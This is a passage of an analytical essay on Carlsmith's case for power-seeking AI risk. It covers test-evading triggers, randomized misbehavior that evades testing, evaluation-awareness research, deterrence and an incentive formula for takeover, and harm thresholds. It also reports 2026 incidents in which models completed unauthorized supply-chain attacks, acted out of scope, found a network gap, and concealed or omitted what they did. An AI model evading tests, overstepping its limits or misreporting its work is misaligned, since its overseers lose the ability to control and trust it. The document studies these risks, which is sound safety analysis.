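In *adversarial training*, developers train a second program to find inputs that make a model misbehave, then penalize the model for misbehaving on them. Christiano uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes whose values nobody has published, to show how a model could defeat this method. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those primes, and badly from then on. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that the second program would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce such an input, so it would fail even with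 complete information about the model. The model only has to multiply two numbers to check the factors, which is much easier, just as checking by hand that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is quicker than finding the factors of 8,051.

The model is practically PS-aligned with respect to this trigger as long as nobody publishes the factors while it is in use. If somebody does, copies around the world could all start misbehaving within hours. Nobody expects this particular number to be a real AI's trigger, but a system that was waiting for a safe moment to misbehave would have reason to rely on a sign that testers couldn't fake, and a real opportunity might provide one. It could be much easier for the system to confirm that it controls 1,000 computers than for testers to fake them convincingly.

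One reply is to test the model on descriptions of inputs. The second program could propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without having to produce the factors. An overseer would then estimate how likely such an input is in deployment and how the model would respond to it. The descriptions need some restrictions, since any model would fail on "an input that makes you want to kill everyone". The overseer also needs tools for examining the model's internal workings that a deceptive model can't fool, which is a demanding requirement.

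Developers can also approach the real situation gradually. They might give a grid controller authority over one simulated substation, then ten, then a whole region, and look for changes in its behavior. Carlsmith's example of the football fans uses a similar idea. He expects this kind of research to be far more powerful on AIs than on people, because researchers can test an AI on an enormous range of inputs at computer speed and repeat the tests after every change to its training. He also thinks that success with the first dangerous inputs would be meaningful evidence about the approach.

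A third option is to use the system only in conditions like those in the tests. Suppose developers managed this perfectly, and the system passed *m* tests before receiving *n* real inputs. If they began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance of at least one failure in use would be

*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

That is about 50% if there are as many tests as real inputs, and about 1% if there are 100 times as many tests.

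If conditions in testing and deployment were identical, a deceptive system would also be unable to tell when testing had ended. Its best plan would be to misbehave at random, with a small probability on each input, so that its first misbehavior might come after deployment. If any misbehavior in testing got it caught, this plan would succeed about 25% of the time with equal numbers of tests and real inputs, but less than 0.4% of the time with 100 times as many tests as real inputs.

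Carlsmith retells a case in which simulated organisms evolved something like this plan. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the organisms reproduced, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and "play dead" during it. Ofria randomized the test's inputs to make it harder to recognize. They then evolved to speed up their reproduction only some of the time, so some of them still passed. These organisms had no intentions, which suggests that selection alone can produce behavior that defeats a test.

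All three replies are much stronger if the system can't tell a test from a real situation. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models can tell the difference.

### Do language models recognize tests?

Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models transcripts of AI systems at work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Their benchmark had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best result was an AUROC of 0.83, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). AUROC here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The figure reached 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. *EvalDetectBench* updates the method with newer transcripts of varied real uses and of the evaluations described in current models' system cards.

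A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* measures only the ability to recognize tests, because methods for measuring how often models consider the question unprompted are still immature. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probe worked in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a probe might detect something superficial, such as the tidy wording of exam questions, even if the model has no belief that it is being tested.

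Recognizing a test matters for safety only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were being evaluated. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models in 2026 and found small effects at most on their answers. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed its compliance with harmful requests. These studies used different models and measured different behavior, so their results don't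 necessarily conflict.

When companies release models, they now track whether the models can tell they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions a case, reported by Anthropic in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model had so often said it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model says this in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak test. This result is only mildly reassuring because, as the report acknowledges, a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

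These findings make it unsafe to assume that a model will behave in use as it did in tests. They don't show that current models are waiting for a chance to misbehave, since a model might act more cautiously in a test simply because the prompt looks suspicious. A supposed test can also turn out to be connected to real systems, as OpenAI's was in July 2026.

Good average recognition of tests also isn't enough for a system to stay hidden. If a system recognized 95% of tests and misbehaved whenever it classified a situation as real, it would misbehave in 50 of 1,000 tests, and testers could catch it each time. To stay hidden, it would have to act only when it was almost certain that a situation was real, and so pass up many real opportunities. An AUROC doesn't measure how often a model can be that certain. The measurements also compare tests with ordinary use, in which a model almost never has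 a chance to seize power. A real chance might be much easier to recognize than an ordinary conversation, or the model might mistake it for a test because it seems too good to be true.

Altering a model's internal activity might reveal how it would behave if it didn't suspect a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code only during evaluations. It added them less often when researchers altered its internal activity to make it act as if it were in deployment. But these researchers knew which behavior they had planted, and testers looking for unknown flaws wouldn't have that advantage.

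### Changes that are not inputs

Even a perfect forecast of a system's inputs wouldn't cover everything that could make it dangerous, because changes such as retraining and edits to the weights don't count as inputs. Engineers could retrain a fully PS-aligned grid controller to save money and end up with one that locks out its operators. The original controller would still count as PS-aligned, because the retrained one is effectively a different system.

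This rule makes sense because enough editing could turn almost any program into a dangerous one, so no system could meet a standard that covered every possible edit. Carlsmith's argument still covers Tuesday's controller, since premises 3 and 4 apply to it as soon as someone deploys it. But any safety test that Monday's controller passed may be worthless for Tuesday's.

The boundary is less clear for systems that keep learning while in use. Suppose three controllers read the same storm reports and become more willing to resist their operators. The first changes because it keeps notes and rereads them, the second because it automatically adjusts its own weights, and the third because engineers retrain it on its records every month. The change counts against the alignment of the first two because the inputs themselves caused it. It seems not to count against the third's, even though the reports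 and the resulting behavior are the same. Carlsmith concedes that such distinctions may be hard to draw. A developer who updates a system every month would do better to ignore the distinction and test every version.

A system can also influence its own retraining. If the third controller falsified its records so that its engineers would train it to value its own control, the falsification would be a response to its inputs and would count as misaligned power-seeking. But if an aligned system builds a second one that turns out to be dangerous, Carlsmith counts this as an alignment failure in the first system only if a problem with that system's objectives caused it.

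### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Developers could test how well they forecast inputs by writing down, before a release, what kinds of input they expect and how often, then comparing this with a year of records of actual inputs. The practical standard would be very hard to apply if one input in ten fell outside every category, but would look much more usable if only one in ten million did and those were mostly harmless. To measure a system's effect on its own inputs, developers could release a new version in a randomly chosen half of their regions and compare the inputs that the old and new versions receive.

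Researchers could also test whether a model's good behavior carries over when it is given more permissions. They could study the model with limited permissions, predict how it will behave with more, and check the prediction while suppressing the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Frequent sudden changes in behavior as the opportunities grew would support Yudkowsky and Soares's position, while predictions that held up over several generations of more capable models would support Carlsmith's.

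Neither result would come from testing a system that had a real chance to take over. By the formula above, ten correct predictions in a row would still leave about a one-in-twelve chance that the next one is wrong. Even that figure assumes the next case is like the previous ten, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

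## Whether limits on capabilities and circumstances are enough

Developers who can't forecast every input may still be able to limit what a system can do, or what it stands to gain by seeking power. Suppose a grid controller would lock out its operators if it could, but has no way to do so and nothing to gain by trying. It has a bad objective, but it is practically PS-aligned as long as those limits hold.

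Carlsmith illustrates this with a contractor called Bob. Each wants money for himself, but Carlsmith can still hire Bob. He pays Bob for his work and doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and legal and social pressures also discourage theft. None of this makes Bob care about the company, and it works only while his abilities stay modest. If Bob became a better hacker, he might get into the account without Carlsmith realizing it, and if he became better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less.

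### Ways to limit a system

One approach is to give a system only short-term, or "myopic", objectives. A controller whose only objective is to maintain today's electricity supply has little reason to spend a year winning its operators' trust so that it can act against them later. Carlsmith adds that a myopic system is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it. But how short-term the objective must be depends on how fast the system works. A controller that needs a month to gain control of a second power station can't use it to help today's supply, but a more capable one that needs only 20 minutes has a reason to try. A system might also tamper with whatever clock defines "today".

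Another approach is to build specialized systems. A system that is very good at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, could be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system and much less dangerous. Specialized tools also often work better. Carlsmith borrows Garfinkel's example of a phone, whose flashlight and camera are worse than the best separate ones. But some specialties are dangerous in themselves. A system that excels only at hacking and copying itself could still spread very widely.

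Developers can also try to stop a system from gaining dangerous abilities while in use, for example by keeping its weights fixed. Finally, they can control its circumstances. Disconnecting its computer from the internet removes some options. Other measures, such as making detection likely or rewarding cooperation, leave options open but make them unattractive.

### When seeking power pays

We can write the incentives as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the probability an agent gives to succeeding if it tries to seize power. Let *S* be the value it places on success, *F* the value it places on failure, and *C* the value it places on cooperating. If it maximizes expected value, it seeks power when

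*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*

If it prefers success to failure, this is the same as

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Success | Failure | Cooperation | Agent acts if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Cooperation pays better | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Failure is worse | 100 | −100 | 60 | 0.8 |
| Success is worth more | 400 | 0 | 60 | 0.15 |
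| Cooperation is worth very little | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |

Bob's pay raises *C*, the threat of prosecution lowers *F*, and keeping him away from the bank account lowers *p*, while becoming a better hacker raises it. An AI system that becomes more capable may also find more uses for power, which raises *S* and lowers the threshold.

For an agent like this, a bad input is one that pushes *p* above the threshold, so the highest value *p* reaches matters more than its average. Suppose a controller's chance of locking out its operators is 0.2 on most days but 0.7 during a software update. It will try to lock them out during the update if its threshold is 0.6, but not if its threshold is 0.9.

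Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives a more detailed version of this comparison. It includes the agent's "inhibitions", meaning its dislike of what it would have to do to gain power, such as lying or killing. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank even if he could get away with it is an inhibition. The framework also includes the value of what the agent would end up with. For example, a peaceful kingdom may be worth taking, but not if the agent would have to destroy it with nuclear weapons to take it.

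The essay argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on takeover being very easy. If *p* is almost 1, the agent can practically ignore the risk of failure, and if it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. Even a slight preference for having power is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom's example is an AI that takes over the world to make extra sure it has made one paperclip.

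A small chance of failure can reverse that conclusion. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and taking over the world would raise this to 99.99%. If a takeover attempt has a 1% chance of failing and getting the paperclip destroyed, trying lowers the chance of having a paperclip to about 99%. The AI should attempt a takeover only if the chance of failure is below about 0.09%.

### Three sets of conditions

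In the 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith places this comparison last among three sets of conditions for the kind of power-seeking he worries about most:

1. *Agency*: the AI can plan, its plans drive its behavior, it sticks to them, and it considers plans that involve seeking power.
2. *Motivation*: it cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful.
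3. *Incentives*: its best option that involves seeking power looks better to it than its best option that doesn't.

Developers could intervene on any of these. Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet the first two sets of conditions, or something close to them, by default, but thinks the case for the third is much less clear. He also complains that discussions of alignment focus on extremes: either an AI so well motivated that people could trust it with any amount of power, or security so good that its motives don't matter. Societies usually combine milder versions of both, making crime difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

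People disagree about how attractive cooperation would be to an AI with alien goals. In a reply to the 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued that such an AI might do better by working and trading than by fighting, because war is costly, other AIs might fight back, and a law-abiding AI could earn enough to buy an enormous number of paperclips. Another commenter expected the AI to place almost no value on cooperating, because its values would hardly overlap with ours and people couldn't credibly promise it a share of the future, so even a small chance of success might tempt it to fight, as in the last row of the table.

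Barnett's argument is strongest while others are powerful enough to enforce the law against the AI. It is also stronger if the AI can get most of what it values with modest resources. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may always prefer the whole world to a share of it.

In a later essay on controlling AIs' options, Carlsmith considers how people might make cooperation more rewarding. They may not know what an AI wants, especially if it is hiding its goals. The AI may not believe their promises, since researchers have already made false offers to models in experiments. A group of rebellious AIs might make it a better offer. Some rewards, such as legal protections for every AI, would favor cooperation even if nobody could tell which AIs were cooperating, because a successful takeover would probably eliminate the laws that granted them. Carlsmith is much warier of threatening AIs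 with punishment, for both moral and practical reasons.

### The case against relying on limits

The first difficulty is that people will want systems without these limits. Companies and governments have long-term goals, and will probably want AI to run factories and manage experiments with less and less supervision. A manufacturer may prefer a flexible robot to one it has to replace whenever the product changes. People could divide the work among narrow systems, but a well-coordinated group of specialists can act like one general agent. Still, the demand for long-term planners has a limit. Carlsmith notes that many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the entire future.

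Limits may also fail as AI becomes more capable. People can block the methods of seizing power that they anticipate, and stop others that they recognize in progress. An AI much better than humans at strategy might use methods people could neither anticipate nor recognize. Limits on capability are of little help with a superintelligence, which is by definition far better than people at almost everything.

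Other AIs might provide the missing skill. Carlsmith thinks they could prevent any single system from becoming able to take over easily. But people would then depend on those AIs not to join a takeover attempt or start their own. Bob's employer would have a similar problem if only other hackers could tell whether Bob had broken into the account, and the employer didn't fully trust those hackers either.

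A third difficulty is that developers may need stronger systems to work out how to make stronger systems safe. They might build some practically PS-aligned AIs and ask them how to align the next generation. Carlsmith warns that those AIs might not have a good enough plan either. The developers would then need even more capable AIs, and might keep going until they could no longer keep the systems safe.

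### Buying time

Limits only have to work until people find something better. Carlsmith is most hopeful about using them on AIs that can't overpower humanity but can greatly speed up safety research. He thinks people should rely on limits only temporarily, and that they will probably need a mature science of shaping AIs' motivations by the time they build superintelligence.

This reply requires an AI to become useful enough before it becomes too dangerous. For example, if limits held up to level 10 on a single scale of capability and an AI could make real progress on alignment at level 8, developers would have a period in which they could use it fairly safely. They would have no such period if the AI needed to reach level 12 to make that progress. Even in the first case, they might have too little time if the research took a year and a competitor would reach level 11 in three months.

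Real systems have uneven abilities, which could help or hurt safety. An AI might become an excellent alignment researcher while remaining poor at persuasion. But studying and modifying AI systems requires a lot of programming skill, which is also useful for breaking into computers. It is reasonable to hope that limits on AI systems will give researchers more time, but not to expect on that basis that they will have enough.

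### Is a deterred system aligned?

Many people would object to calling a system "aligned" if it would seize power as soon as it got a good chance. Carlsmith's definition does allow a hostile system to be practically PS-aligned if it is deterred from seeking power. But he counts it as power-seeking when a system misleads people about its goals, so a hostile system that assures its testers it is friendly doesn't qualify. It would have to be deterred from deceiving them too.

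Changing which systems we call "aligned" wouldn't change the danger. Suppose that of 100 deployed systems, 50 have good objectives, 30 are hostile but reliably deterred, and 20 are hostile and will seek power. Carlsmith would call 80 of them practically PS-aligned, while a critic who reserved the word for good objectives would call only 50 aligned, but the same 20 would seek power under either definition. The critic's definition would make premise 3 easier to defend, because building an aligned system would be harder, but it would make premise 4 harder to defend, because a system could be misaligned and never seek power.

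The distinction matters when capabilities or circumstances change. If an upgrade makes the systems better at hacking, the 30 deterred ones may become dangerous, while the 50 with good objectives have no new reason to misbehave. The two groups' records could look identical until then. Yudkowsky's AI that keeps searching for a way around its security and finding none poses the same problem. A developer who calls a system practically PS-aligned should therefore say whether that depends on its objectives or on limits that might fail.

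### How OpenAI used limits in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber capabilities.

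This limits the model's circumstances more than its abilities, and it mainly defends against people who might misuse the model. A model that refuses to help a user hack a company could still hack one itself while pursuing some other task.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested for something like this before the release, in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which secretly insert malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes continued even after testers told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. In some cases it reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

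We would expect this increase if limits weaken as capability grows, but it doesn't show that Astra was more willing to break the rules. The results would have been the same if both models had attempted an attack in half their runs, with Sol succeeding in about 13% of its attempts and Astra in about 58%. The institute also cautioned that the models may have behaved differently because they recognized the simulation.

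OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the tests, and in some of them didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

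Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between these problems and "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task. A rule that forbids the easiest way to do a task is an obstacle, so a model that learns to push through obstacles may also learn to break rules.

Shelving a model protects the public from it, but the developer may still be running similar models internally. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a September 20 incident involving a different OpenAI model. The model was supposed to be offline during training, but an agent found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Like Bob's employer, OpenAI thought it had removed an option that was still available. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours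 later. It then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models.

The pause was brief. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that OpenAI built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. OpenAI also tightened the default restrictions on risky cybersecurity requests, but acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate research and that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

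The models' abilities grew at the same time. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter model for everyday work, succeeded in 50.5% and costs about a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra. Restrictions designed for the most powerful model may therefore soon have to cover a much cheaper one. However, neither GPT-6.2 model could break into a fully protected target or solve any of the 15 hardest challenges.

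The safety results were mixed. When reporting on their work, both new models more often left out obstacles they had met. In early tests, they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals and said it was investigating the omissions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when OpenAI was evaluating it.

OpenAI has also tried specialization. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes a version of Astra that OpenAI trained to look for security flaws only in targets a researcher has authorized. The model's safety test draws on the Hugging Face break-in. Carlsmith had a different kind of specialization in mind, since hacking is an ability he would want to leave out. Safety here depends on the model staying within the authorized targets, so the limit is partly a matter of its objectives.

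These events show that a developer will sometimes give up a release and some usefulness to keep a limit in place. They also show strong commercial pressure, since a more capable model was on sale less than two months later.

### Evidence that limits scale

The most direct evidence on whether limits are enough would come from applying the same limits to several generations of models. Researchers would need to count attempts to cross a limit as well as successes, to separate a model's willingness to try from its skill. Attempts staying rare as models got better at hacking would support relying on limits for longer. If attempts rose with the chance of success, the limits had probably been discouraging them mainly by making success unlikely.

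Given the cost-benefit condition, researchers could extend the experiment proposed earlier, which varies how much unauthorized access would help a model. In a convincing simulation, they could also vary the chance of getting that access, the penalty for failure and the reward for cooperating. Deterrence would look promising if better rewards for cooperating reliably reduced attempts. It would look much worse if the model still sought access when cooperating was clearly better for it, as a system that weighs consequences badly might.

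Developers could also record who finds each security gap first. In September, OpenAI's agent used the gap in the network before the company had closed it. If people and trusted tools found nearly all the gaps before each new generation of models did, the limits would be keeping up with the models' capabilities. It would be a warning if the models found a growing share first, even if none of those gaps had caused serious harm.

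The case for using limits to buy time needs evidence that AIs working under those limits have produced methods that make the next generation safer. The best sign would be that a method an earlier model helped develop kept a newer model behaving well when researchers relaxed some of its limits in a safe setting.

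## How much harm counts as high-impact

When the limits on an AI system fail, the result may be trivial. One small act, such as the robot policeman pinning down the wrong person, can be enough to make an APS system practically PS-misaligned if a flawed objective caused the act. Premise 3 could therefore be true even if AI never did anyone much harm, so premise 4 has to add a requirement about the scale of harm.

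Premise 3 is only that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones, so it could be true even if developers always built safe ones. Premise 4 adds the claims that developers will deploy some dangerous systems, that these systems will receive bad inputs, and that the harm will be large. The claim about bad inputs follows almost automatically once practically PS-misaligned systems are in use.

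### The trillion-dollar figure

Carlsmith sets the threshold for high-impact harm at $1 trillion in total damage, in 2021 dollars. For comparison, he puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion, both below the threshold, and the cost of Covid-19 in the United States at about $16 trillion, well above it.

Carlsmith writes "say" before the trillion-dollar figure, so he means it as an illustration, not a sharp boundary. His only time limit on the damage is 2070, the date that applies to all six premises. If APS systems came into use in 2030 and the harm built up evenly until then, $25 billion a year would be enough to reach a trillion. That is about one Hurricane Katrina every six years, which many people would find much less alarming than a single trillion-dollar disaster.

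Multiplying Carlsmith's first four probabilities, including his 65% for premise 4, gives about 13.5%. This was in effect his 2021 estimate of the chance of this much damage by 2070. Even if that damage occurred, he thought it more likely than not that people would avoid permanent disempowerment.

His 65% is fairly high because, under the earlier premises, dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones and people have strong reasons to use them. He expects the least responsible developers to go first and put pressure on the others. He is also pessimistic about international coordination, and points out that the greatest harm would be to the long-term future, which developers have little incentive to consider.

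He had three reasons for doubt. He expected smaller incidents to come first, so a disaster this large would mean people hadn't responded to them well enough. The systems' abilities or planning horizons might also be too limited to do so much damage. And companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake on this scale. Elsewhere in the report he mentions the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

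The last reason is weaker than it looks for very large disasters. If losing $50 billion would bankrupt a developer, a $1 trillion disaster gives it no more financial reason to be careful than a $50 billion one.

### When damage and danger come apart

High-impact power-seeking matters to the argument because it could make people lose control, and money is a poor measure of that loss. Suppose an APS system that manages power stations seeks permanent control of them. It offers its services cheaply to utilities in 40 countries, secretly designs its software so that nobody can replace it, and lies about this when asked. Electricity gets cheaper and there are no blackouts. The system does no damage that would count toward the trillion dollars, yet 40 countries can no longer maintain their electricity supply without its cooperation. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system could gain power mainly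 by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

Harm can also count toward the threshold without threatening anyone's control. Imagine two million bookkeeping systems that, because of flawed objectives, each steal from their employers to rent computing power. Each takes $500,000 on average before an auditor notices and shuts it down. Over 20 years the thefts add up to $1 trillion, and one more theft would make premise 4 true if these are APS systems. But no system ever has much power, and people easily correct every one. Arguably, the damage is smaller than the amount stolen, because theft moves money instead of destroying it.

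Someone also has to decide how much of each loss the power-seeking caused. Suppose an ice storm would have done $900 billion of damage on its own, but grid controllers lock out their operators, which prolongs the blackout and brings the total to $1.2 trillion. The lockouts caused only $300 billion of that. Investigators might argue for years about what would have happened without them. They would also have to distinguish misaligned power-seeking from ordinary bugs, false beliefs and human misuse in thousands of smaller incidents, and many of those may never be investigated that closely.

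It is also unclear how to count deaths. If each death counts as $10 million, roughly the value that US government agencies use, 100,000 deaths reach the threshold without any damage to property. If only property and lost income count, an attack could kill that many people and fall far short. The comparisons don't settle which method to use, because the Covid-19 figure, from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, includes a value for lost lives and poor health, while estimates of hurricane damage usually don't.

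Measuring how long people took to regain control, as well as how much the incident cost, would help. By cost alone, the bookkeeping systems rank higher, because they cost a trillion dollars and the power-station system costs nothing. But an auditor can stop each bookkeeping system in an afternoon, while people may never get rid of the power-station system.

### What the reviewers' numbers mean

The people who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy gave premise 4 probabilities ranging from 10% (an anonymous reviewer) to 95% (the philosopher David Wallace). The median among the 11 who gave it a separate probability was 65%, the same as Carlsmith's.

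The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about the premises. Twenty-one of them answered independently in 2022, and their estimates for premise 4 ranged from 0.001% to 100%, with a median of 30%. After they discussed the questions and updated their answers, the group's estimate in May 2023 was 25%.

We can't compare these figures directly, because each assumes that the first three premises are true. Wallace put the chance of that at about 2.4%, while the anonymous reviewer's figures imply 36%. The table shows each forecaster's probability of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is the product of their first four probabilities.

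| Forecaster | Premise 4, given premises 1–3 | Premises 1–4 together | Premise 5, given premises 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reviewer | 10% | 3.6% | 90% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 8.8% | 50% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 13.5% | 40% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 47% | 95% |
| David Wallace | 95% | 2.3% | 75% |

The anonymous reviewer therefore thought this much damage more likely than Wallace did, even though the reviewer gave premise 4 the lowest probability and Wallace gave it the highest. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree less about the chance of this much damage than about premise 4. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than he did, so their estimate came to about 10%, compared with his 13.5%. They differ far more on whether the power-seeking would go on to permanently disempower humanity,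 which he gave a 40% chance and they gave 5%.

The forecasters may also have been answering different questions. Open Philanthropy told its reviewers they would be giving "rough subjective probabilities to imprecisely operationalized claims", and that it wanted only a loose sense of their views. Carlsmith warns that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. One superforecaster gave separate answers for two definitions of strategic awareness.

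A reviewer who imagines APS systems as extremely formidable may think them unlikely by 2070 but easily able to do a trillion dollars of damage. Another, who imagines something closer to a good office assistant, may give premise 1 a high probability and premise 4 a low one, even if both reviewers expect the same future. Forecasters who count 40 years of small thefts will also give higher probabilities than those who imagine a single disaster. Carlsmith thinks the overall probability of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous than the probabilities of the separate premises, so it is probably safer to compare.

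### Would people get a warning first?

Soares gave no separate figure for premise 4. He thinks only a narrow band of capability would allow a system to do this much damage while leaving people able to correct it, since a weaker system couldn't do the damage and a stronger one could take over.

Soares's view that abilities can increase very suddenly helps explain this. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says that an AI which gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine doesn't get 90% of the machine's impact. He also says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith finds the second example more convincing. He responds to the first by pointing out that early planes flew only a few hundred feet, and that it took time to build ones that could cross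 the Atlantic.

The size of the jumps in capability between generations matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system can do a trillion dollars of damage at capability level 60 and can take over at level 65. If each new generation gains ten levels, there is only about a 50% chance that any generation will land between those two points. If each gains one level, five generations will land there.

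But the band is narrow only if one system has to do all the damage. Carlsmith's figure is a total across all systems, so a thousand incidents costing just over $1 billion each would also exceed it, and systems far too weak to take over could cause all of them. People might learn less from a thousand scattered incidents than from comparable damage in a single week, though, especially if a different company was to blame for each one.

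If Soares is right, premise 4 doesn't become less likely, because a takeover would probably do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Premises 4 and 5 would then come true at almost the same time, and the damage would come too late to serve as a warning.

Carlsmith expects a more gradual escalation. He uses "warning shots" to mean misaligned power-seeking that people notice and correct in comparatively weak but still strategically aware systems. For example, a system might lie to its testers or try to break out of a contained environment. He finds it plausible that worse incidents would follow, in which deployed systems steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, but people still contain them. Each incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, and a frightening enough one might lead to worldwide bans that had seemed out of the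 question.

On this view, a trillion-dollar disaster would happen only after many smaller ones had failed to prompt enough change. This may explain why the anonymous reviewer gave the unusual combination of 10% for premise 4 and 90% for premise 5. The reviewer was optimistic that warning shots and the reactions to them would prevent high-impact failures. If such a failure happened anyway, those reactions must have been inadequate, and there would be less reason to expect them to prevent something worse.

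Carlsmith also allows that there may be few warnings. A system may need much the same understanding to see what it could gain from power as to see when it would get caught. If so, there might be only a short period of clumsy, obvious attempts to gain power, or none at all.

In an online exchange with Carlsmith, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo argued that if APS systems arrived by 2035, there would be no warning shots and too little time for governments to react. Carlsmith replied that he expected some warning shots whether the systems arrived before or after 2035. Soares doubts that people would respond well even if they got a warning, citing the response to the coronavirus as an example of how the world handles a trillion-dollar warning shot.

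### Thresholds in laws and company rules

Governments and companies use lower thresholds than Carlsmith's because theirs determine who has to act, and when. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after she and the legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's approach more closely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

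| Threshold | Harm to people | Financial harm | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted in 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | More than $1 billion of property damage in one incident | Large developers must publish plans for managing the risk of such harm |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of such harm |
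| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development too for "Critical" ones |
| Premise 4 | No separate figure | More than $1 trillion across all systems | Nothing, since it is a forecast |

The first three thresholds count harm to people separately from financial damage, so applying them doesn't require putting a price on a life. They also cover the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" because of what it could do, although it had not caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

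California's law also covers some events that cause no damage. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They generally have 15 days to tell the state. The power-station system that lied about being replaceable might well fall under this rule if its developer caught the lie, although it would add nothing to Carlsmith's total.

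### Where the incidents of 2026 fall

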